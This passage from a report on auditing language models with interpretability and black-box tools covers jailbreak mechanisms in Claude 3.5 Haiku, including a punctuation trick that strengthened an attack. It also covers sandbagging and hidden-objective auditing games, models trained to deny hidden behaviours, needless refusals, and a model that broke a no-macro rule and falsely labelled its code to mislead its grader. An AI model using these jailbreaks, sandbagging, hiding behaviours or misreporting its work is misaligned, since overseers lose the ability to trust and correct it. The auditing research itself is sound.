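LOCA also defines refusal narrowly, counting a success when the first token matches that of the original refusal. In about 10% of the successful jailbreaks of Llama, the reply already began with the same word as the refusal, which left LOCA almost nothing to correct. In one case, the model opened with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then gave a second answer that complied. When Kumar and Ahuja used a separate grader to check complete replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks, LOCA again stopped more of them than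 the other two methods.

### Tracing a jailbreak through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A LOCA explanation lists features but doesn't show how they affect one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method, which builds a more readable copy of the model by replacing its neurons with 30 million features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to several later ones. An attribution graph then shows which features influenced which others in producing a particular output token.

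Researchers studied a jailbreak that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asks the model, Haiku, to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, wrote a sentence of instructions and only then refused. When asked directly how to make a bomb, it refused at once.

In the graph, separate groups of features each contributed part of the word, and nothing combined them into the concept of a bomb before the word appeared in the reply. This suggests that Haiku had not decoded the word before it began to answer. In an earlier study that Kumar and Ahuja cite, by contrast, models correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

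Haiku still didn't refuse after writing the word "bomb". The two most relevant harmful-request features reached only about 30% and 10% of the strength they had when the question was asked directly. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the request to make something. To test this, they activated a "make a bomb" feature at the "bomb" token, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply, which could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of a refusal to 6% at most.

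The late refusal seemed to depend on the end of the sentence. Features that mark a new sentence combined with harmful-request features to produce the word "However". The graph missed part of this mechanism because the readable copy reuses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly refused without the "However". When they let the attention patterns change as well, it kept complying. An auditor who ran only one of these experiments would have misjudged what the features do.

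Lindsey and colleagues chose this case because the method worked. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

### Predicting failures nobody has seen

These explanations all start from a prompt whose outcome the researchers already knew. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the comparison between attribution graphs for clean and attacked prompts, but it also starts from known outcomes. Features that could reveal a weakness before an attacker found it would be more useful to an auditor.

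Kirch, Weisser and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024). They built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and tried them on five open-weight models with three to eight billion weights. They trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the activations at the end of the prompt. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

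Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' behavior. When they changed the activations until a probe with a small hidden layer predicted that a jailbreak would fail, the models complied with fewer harmful requests. The drop was larger than the one from a short round of safety fine-tuning on the same data. Changing the activations in the opposite direction nearly doubled the attacks' success rate. Changes made using probes that measure a single direction had weaker effects, which suggests that one direction doesn't capture everything that makes a jailbreak work.

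To test the probes on unfamiliar attacks, Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful attack methods out of the training data in turn. On the omitted method, the probes' accuracy was often worse than guessing and typically averaged under 70%. The Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training, was the exception. Accuracy worse than guessing means that patterns associated with success in known attacks can predict the wrong outcome for a new one. The researchers note that universal features might still exist in a form their probes can't detect.

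Circuit tracing has had some success on a much smaller scale. If Haiku could refuse only after starting a new sentence, then a reply without punctuation should delay the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues added an instruction to leave out punctuation to the jailbreak, which became somewhat more effective. They don't report a success rate, and the new prompt is a variant of one they already had. Still, they used the model's internals to work out how to strengthen the attack before they tried it.

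Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested another prediction on a failed jailbreak that spells "bomb" with spaces between the letters. They had expected Haiku to refuse it for the same reason it refuses the direct question, but the graph contained no features that were clearly about making a bomb, and the word "make" had little influence. If the graph was right, Haiku should still refuse when "make" was replaced with "detect". Haiku did refuse this harmless version, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to build a bomb. It also refused a short, direct question about how to detect a bomb when "bomb" was spelled with spaces.

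The researchers found this unexpectedly, as they had chosen the prompt as a routine comparison. Needless refusals also matter to a firm that uses a model to answer customers. However, the graph didn't show why the spaces had this effect. When Chen and Lindsey tried to trace the harmful-request features back to their source, they mostly reached parts of the calculation that the readable copy doesn't capture.

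Lindsey and colleagues made a similar prediction about Haiku's tendency to agree with users. Haiku can't calculate the cosine of a large number without a calculator, and when a user suggested an answer, the graph showed the model working backwards from it. When they changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On a square root that it could calculate, Haiku kept giving the correct answer.

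Researchers have used feature analysis to predict how small changes to a known prompt will affect a model, and in Chen and Lindsey's case it exposed a fault nobody was looking for. None of these studies used it to discover a new type of jailbreak. Evidence from Kirch and colleagues suggests that this will be difficult, at least with simple probes, because different attacks rely on different features.

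### What SAEs miss

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can contain the cause, as it seems to have done for Chen and Lindsey. Inserting an SAE into a running model can hide jailbreaks as well as backdoors. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) found that a gradient-based jailbreak attack had a median success rate of 55% on six ordinary models and 19% on the same models with an SAE inserted. They see this as a possible defense, but an auditor should run the jailbreak tests without the SAE.

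A feature list also tends to leave out inactive features, but a jailbreak may succeed because a safety feature stays off. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs don't explain why a refusal circuit failed to activate. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) proposes a score that also accounts for how strongly a feature is suppressed and how important it is for safety, so that the search can find these inactive features. Comparing the jailbroken prompt with the refused original also helps find them, because they are active in the original.

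Feature labels can also be wrong. Chen and Lindsey found features that appeared, from their publicly displayed examples, to be specifically about making bombs. When they wrote more varied prompts, one of these features was just as active on usernames containing the word "bomb", on a line of code and on a bomb emoji. The examples had come from too narrow a collection of text. An auditor can catch some of these mistakes by writing new prompts that should activate a feature if its label is right, and others that shouldn't.

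The SAE's training text also determines which features it can find. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on general text. Kumar and Ahuja found Llama much easier to interpret than Gemma 2, which they credit to a Llama SAE whose training data included chats. If the mail firm's auditor downloads an SAE that wasn't trained on conversations, a lack of refusal features may be due to the SAE rather than the model.

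Even two SAEs trained on the same text can divide up the activations differently. Chen and Batson, elsewhere in *Circuits Updates*, discuss research by Sun and colleagues that compared SAEs from several training runs. Features active on a large share of tokens covered the same overall region of activation space in each run, but their individual directions often differed. A feature number therefore identifies a feature only within the exact SAE it came from, and an important feature should ideally have a counterpart in a second SAE.

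Interventions can mislead too, because a model may have more than one way to produce a refusal. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* reports that Prakash and colleagues, in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), found "hydra" features, which stay inactive until other features are suppressed. Even if switching off a feature has no effect, the feature may still matter when its backup is inactive.

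These problems make it hard to say how much an SAE adds to an audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blind test in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperform, and reports that its authors disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant calculations, so finding nothing should only slightly increase confidence in a model.

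### Comparison with a code finding

The "Developer Mode" explanation is one of the clearest results of this research, so it is fair to compare it with the first finding from the safetensors audit.

| | Safetensors finding | "Developer Mode" explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One function in a named file | Two tokens of one prompt at layer 11, and two features of a particular SAE |
| Cause | The function never compares the tensors' positions with the total size of the data | A harmful-request feature is too weak and a code-request feature is too strong |
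| Reproducibility | Anyone can build a bad file and load it | Anyone with the weights, the SAE and the prompt can repeat the two patches |
| Inputs affected | Any file with extra data at the end | One prompt, until someone tests others |

The model explanation does well on reproducibility. Its location is precise but less useful than a line number, because the two features are also involved in many other conversations, so the developer can't simply correct them. The cause is also less certain. The same jailbreak has a two-patch explanation at layer 11 and a different, five-patch explanation at layer 3. Both sets of patches restore the refusal, which shows that each is enough to stop the jailbreak but doesn't establish what caused it.

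The largest difference is in the range of inputs each explanation covers. A programmer can read the faulty function and work out that it will accept every file with extra data at the end, without trying them all. The two features don't allow a similar deduction about other jailbreaks. LOCA was designed to explain individual cases, and in the work on Haiku, hiding a word in initials and spelling it with spaces led to different behavior for different reasons, even though the two cases are similar.

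An auditor can estimate by experiment how widely an explanation applies. For the mail firm, the auditor would strengthen or weaken the features that explain the story jailbreak, by the same amounts, on 100 other successful jailbreaks and 100 ordinary customer questions. If the model then refused 70 of the jailbreaks and only two of the ordinary questions, the auditor would have good evidence of a shared weakness. If it refused only the original jailbreak, the explanation would apply only to that prompt.

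In either case, the auditor's report should give the behavior as the finding and list the features only as a proposed cause. It should include the SAE's file hash and the intervention results so that another auditor can check the features.

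## Translating internal activity into plain language

Reading a list of SAE features takes practice, and some labels will be wrong. Researchers have therefore started training language models to describe activations in sentences. With such a tool, the mail firm's auditor could pick the point where the audited model starts to answer the question about the neighbor's order, and ask the tool what the activations there encode about the customer's identity.

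### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to accept activations as part of its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The auditor runs the model under investigation, called the target, on some text and saves the residual stream at the tokens of interest. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each saved activation, and a question in ordinary words. Early in the oracle's own calculation, software adds each saved activation $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the oracle's activation $\mathbf{h}_i$ at the matching placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

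$$\mathbf{h}'_i = \mathbf{h}_i + \lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert \, \frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert}.$$

If the placeholder's activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the saved one is (0, 20), the software adds (0, 5) to the placeholder's activation to get (3, 9). The oracle then writes its answer like any other language model.

Training used about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle answered questions about the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a movie review was positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after those whose activations were saved. The training activations all came from the original models, but Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on fine-tuned versions.

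The hardest test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On models that secretly follow encoded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. A 21% success rate is still low, and the oracle doesn't indicate which answers are correct. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it usually gives an answer even when the answer is a guess.

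An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the target's input text from the activations and answering from that text, which the auditor could have read directly. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favorite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Haiku, while an untrained copy of the open models scored about 5%. So at least some of the information came from what the target had learned. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes text reconstruction as a serious problem for evaluating oracles. It recommends better training conversations, using activations from several layers at once, and adding the saved activations at greater strength.

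### Describing an activation so that it can be rebuilt

An oracle needs a question, and the question may suggest an answer. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models from two modified copies of the target. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the average error as small as possible, and a score shows how much of the variation in the activations survives the trip through text:

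$$L = \text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{score} = 1 - \frac{L}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h} - \overline{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}.$$

AR is the reconstructor and $\overline{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. If the average squared distance between the activations and $\overline{\mathbf{h}}$ is 0.5 and the average squared reconstruction error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

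This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a model might be attending to in a text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions that led to better reconstructions, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting behavior. The score fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French, which suggests that the two copies weren't relying on a private code.

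The main test was an auditing game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the model that grades replies during training. The training gave the model dozens of odd habits, and an AI agent had to find the motive behind them. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the target's training data. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, as an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the target often mentioned individual habits but never the motive.

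### From a description to a follow-up prompt

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The researchers used an NLA to describe the activations at individual tokens throughout the message. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker.

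To test whether "vodka" was causing the switch from English to Russian, the researchers replaced it with "champagne". The model still replied in Russian, so something else in the message was enough to cause the switch. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions of the model's internal activity long before the reply began, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared.

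Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. An audit report could rely on the replies, the edited prompt and the faulty data. The NLA's descriptions helped the researchers find the cause, but this evidence doesn't depend on the descriptions being accurate.

But the NLA may not have been necessary. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a description of the behavior and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 included faulty data of this kind among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. An auditor trying to explain one strange behavior can start by asking an ordinary language model for suggestions.

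### Getting a fine-tuned model to report what it learned

Oracles and NLAs describe a model's state at a particular token, while an introspection adapter is meant to reveal lasting habits. Shenoy and colleagues prepared nearly 700 fine-tuned models with known behaviors, such as playing down fire risks or answering math questions correctly only after a password. They then trained one adapter across many of these models. With the adapter attached, each model had to describe its own behavior when asked general questions, such as whether it did anything unusual on certain kinds of prompts. A further round of training favored accurate reports over plausible but wrong ones.

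The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained to deny them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behavior in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right, so a client would still have to find out which guess was right.

The adapters tend to describe what a model does, but not why it does it or what triggers it. On a Llama version of the auditing-game model, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 habits, compared with two without it, but it never revealed the motive. Its reports on the models that answered harmful requests in cipher never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues think this is because the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages during training, so the models never learned to write about it.

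The adapter was also tested on two models that deliberately underperform, which human investigators had failed to detect reliably. It reported some kind of underperformance in 33% of replies, but also in 15.8% of replies from models that don't have this behavior. To use that difference, an auditor would need many replies, and clean models for comparison.

An adapter works on fine-tuned versions of the model it was built for, so the mail firm would have to know which model its own was fine-tuned from. Flaws in the original model are harder to detect. An early version of the adapter correctly reported two behaviors added by fine-tuning 22% and 26% of the time. When the same behaviors were already present in the model the adapter was built on, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A seller who controls the weights can also defeat the adapter, as the dispute over attackers showed.

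The reports are in the first person, but Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the models actually introspect. In a related experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data to predict how changes to a prompt would affect Qwen's behavior. Llama did as well as Qwen, and the two also did equally well when trained to predict Llama's behavior. The models apparently learned about the target from the examples, without any special access to their own internals.

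### When a fluent description is false

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. One description of a rhyme about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. An auditor can catch these mistakes by reading the input, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so its account of that reasoning may be only a plausible guess.

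Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input stayed about as common throughout training. Claims were true more often when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. The oracles they trained were harder to judge, because a false answer could build on the wording of the question. Rewording a question could shift the scores by about ten percentage points.

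An auditor can partly check a description by deleting one claim and rebuilding the activation from what remains. If the reconstruction gets worse, the claim probably contained information about the original activation. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual descriptions were noisy. False claims also helped more when they were related to the subject. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still points towards Korean history. A good reconstruction is therefore better evidence for a description's theme than for its details.

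A stronger check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. In the carrot rhyme, the prompt gave Opus 4.6 the first line and the model had to write the second. Before it wrote anything, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end its line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's real activation at the end of the first line:

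$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

With a large enough strength $\alpha$, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and usually ended on "mouse" or "house". The researchers count the method as successful only about half the time, because some of the lines were odd or incoherent. Adding anything about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan.

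Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a system prompt that promised a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the description, changing only the reward to a penalty, and the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

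### Testing whether descriptions predict behavior

A correct explanation should also help an auditor predict what the model will do when the input changes. Suppose a description of the story jailbreak suggests that the mail firm's model misclassifies the customer as a warehouse employee. Then adding a sentence that identifies the writer as a customer should restore the refusal.

The August 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues tested descriptions this way on a large scale, on behaviors nobody had planted. An AI investigator searched a model's replies to mostly real user prompts for unexpected behavior, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 replies. The investigator traced the error to the parameter names, because it appeared in only one of 30 replies when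 they were changed to `a` and `b`.

Each experiment became a claim that a particular edit would substantially change a particular behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points. Another AI model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could consult an oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. These are the AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5.

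| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. More tool calls didn't help Opus, and neither did a night of automated attempts to improve its instructions.

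The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behavior, but almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims about Gemma, an NLA description stated the cause for only three. The predictor had to infer the connection, and with the NLA, Opus answered more often that an edit wouldn't matter. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

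In one example from an earlier run, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. But changing it made the behavior disappear. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer, because the prompt contained "xqc" only in that default.

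The successes on secret words and hidden motives came from tests on models with planted behaviors, which may be why these results seem to conflict with them. A secret word stands out in a description because it appears nowhere in the conversation. When an ordinary prompt misleads a model, the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which part of it matters. These tools are therefore likely to help an auditor more with planted flaws than with jailbreaks or errors from ordinary training.

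The predictor in the study couldn't edit prompts or activations, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. An auditor has no such restriction. A full investigation of one behavior cost about $1 to $2 in charges for the investigating model, so when a suspected cause is in the prompt, it makes sense to change the prompt and rerun the model. Descriptions could still be useful where no clean experiment exists, although their failure in cases that can be checked is a reason to doubt them in the others.

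### Reading models before release

No clean experiment shows whether a model suspects that it is being tested. If it does, good behavior in a safety test may not carry over to real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, but did not. In one run, its written reasoning contained no sign of suspicion, but an NLA description included the words "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

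During its pre-release work on Opus 4.6, Anthropic found signs of such suspicion in 16% of conversations from a test of destructive coding, though the model never mentioned it in writing. The figure was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary use. The signs became more common when researchers steered the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and tended to become less common when they made the test prompts more realistic. The researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation if any description mentioned a test, so the percentages are better for comparing tests than as absolute rates. In the blackmail test, this method detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

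The audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a case of apparent deception. The model had instructions not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and added a variable called `No_macro_used` with the value "True". Anyone reading the code could have found the broken rule and the false label, but the NLA descriptions added evidence about the motive, because they suggested that the model was trying to mislead whoever graded the task.

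Developers report such findings in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's capabilities and safety tests. Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 mostly present these findings with warnings about how far to trust the tools. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

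Incidents like these have helped change what interpretability researchers work on. Anthropic's team long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain fully how the parts produce behavior. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and the team increasingly has to find out why a model did something it shouldn't have. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

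Models' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey sees this as a reason to monitor activations directly. Turning activations into text has proved more practical than explaining the whole model, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production.

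The NLAs published in May generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so running them on every token becomes impractically slow once a conversation exceeds roughly 10,000 tokens. A monitor for live traffic presumably has to read only selected activations or use a tool that needs less compute. Anthropic's team doesn't yet consider its monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

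## Testing white-box and black-box tools on models with planted behaviours

Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's flaws, so nobody can say how many an auditing tool missed. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organizers know the answer, they can give investigators different tools and count how many succeed with each. No other setting allows such a direct comparison of white-box and black-box tools, although a fair comparison is still hard to arrange.

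### Games with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model to audit that secretly tried to exploit flaws in its reward model. Anthropic later used the same model to test its natural-language autoencoders. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to show which tools led to the success, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test.

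AI agents can play as often as the organizers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and a search tool for the model's training data were key to winning. Buyers often can't search the training data, as with the clinic whose vendor refused to share it. Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

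Auditing games are much easier to win when the model doesn't hide anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a human and an auditing agent together examined five models. They identified all three that Anthropic had trained to openly sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones.

### The sandbagging game

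Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. One, code-named Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task, while the other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave some of the models harmless but distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages in the middle of an argument.

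In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers, and relying on them would have led to somewhat better answers. But they also reacted to the double negatives, as the red team had expected, and the blue team didn't trust them over the transcripts.

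In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer exposed it by sharply raising its scores. The team also cleared one of the harmless models, but it withdrew its correct verdict on Oak and finished with two of five verdicts correct. The team had run out of time to try the same training on the hacking challenges, where later analysis suggests it would have exposed Oak. The method can also raise false alarms, because some of the harmless models improved after training too.

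So the most useful method needed the weights to change the model and observe the effects. This use is easy to forget because "white-box access" usually suggests reading activations.

The rules probably made black-box testing look worse than it is. The red team could train its models against the kinds of black-box test it expected, but not against white-box detectors. The study used only ten models, including those in a practice game, which is too few to estimate any method's detection rate reliably.

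### Models that keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared white-box and black-box tools on models that use a piece of information but deny having it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third answers as if it knew the user's gender. A small language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret from the extra material each tool provided.

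Two black-box methods did best. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. User persona sampling means having the model write the user's next message instead of its own, on the theory that training the assistant to keep a secret may not affect how it imitates a user. Both methods led the auditor to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction. Hardly any method worked when the auditor asked directly about the secret word.

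SAEs also helped, as did the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into the words the model would predict from it. Both helped less than prefilling when the auditor asked a model directly for its secret. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, in which case the secret would not be in its activations. Readings from the model before the secret was added mostly gave no benefit, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning.

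In an earlier draft, the white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word. The training data was almost all word game, which constantly biased the model's activations towards the secret. Most of that success disappeared when Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, even though the tools and the kind of secret stayed the same.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to see how much such results depend on how the test models were trained. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behavior appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

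In the first method of planting a behavior, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 3,000 transcripts that show the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. The second method used 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, behaved in the chosen way. When told in the system prompt that it is PRISM-4, the fine-tuned model behaves as the documents describe.

Many of the models admitted to their behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used an automated red team to elicit confessions, then had another model rewrite the replies to remove the confessions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the models on the rewritten replies, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also penalized the original confessions. In the first release, described by Sheshadri and colleagues in March 2026, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts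 before this training and about 2% after KTO. For transcript-trained models, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It could always chat with the target and change its system prompt, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each configuration was run 16 times on each target model, or 896 times in all.

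| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Chat plus text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat plus scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat plus scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat plus scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat plus Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

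Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without marking anything as a user's message or a reply. In the scaffolded versions, a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results together. The scaffold doesn't change the agent's access to the model, so the improvement of 17 to 23 points comes from using that access better. Petri is a separate open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to test another. Here the agent could read the 50 most suspicious of the resulting conversations.

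The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the target model was trained.

| How the target learned the behavior | Training against confession | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
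| Transcripts | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

Activation oracles and one form of steering were the strongest of the five tools. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any of the four types.

The black-box lead is just as uneven. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the transcript-trained models. This gap makes sense because a model trained on documents about its own behavior tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text. On the hardest type, transcripts with KTO, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark of only transcript-trained models would have shown a much smaller difference between black-box and white-box tools.

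One method that needs the weights, the introspection adapter, did compete with the best black-box tools. In tests by Shenoy and colleagues, it scored 59%, well above the 44% of the best other white-box method. The best black-box tool now scores 58%, so the adapter's lead over black-box tools may have mostly disappeared, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because Sheshadri and colleagues have since retrained the KTO models.

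### When good evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool without the agent, by asking another model whether the tool's output pointed to the hidden behavior. Several tools that did well on this check made no difference to the agent's success rate, or lowered it. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap, and the agents' logs show several ways it arises.

The agent often hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. With the plain version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviors that the scaffolded version reliably brought out. With prefilling, the agent often started the target's reply with words the target would probably have written anyway.

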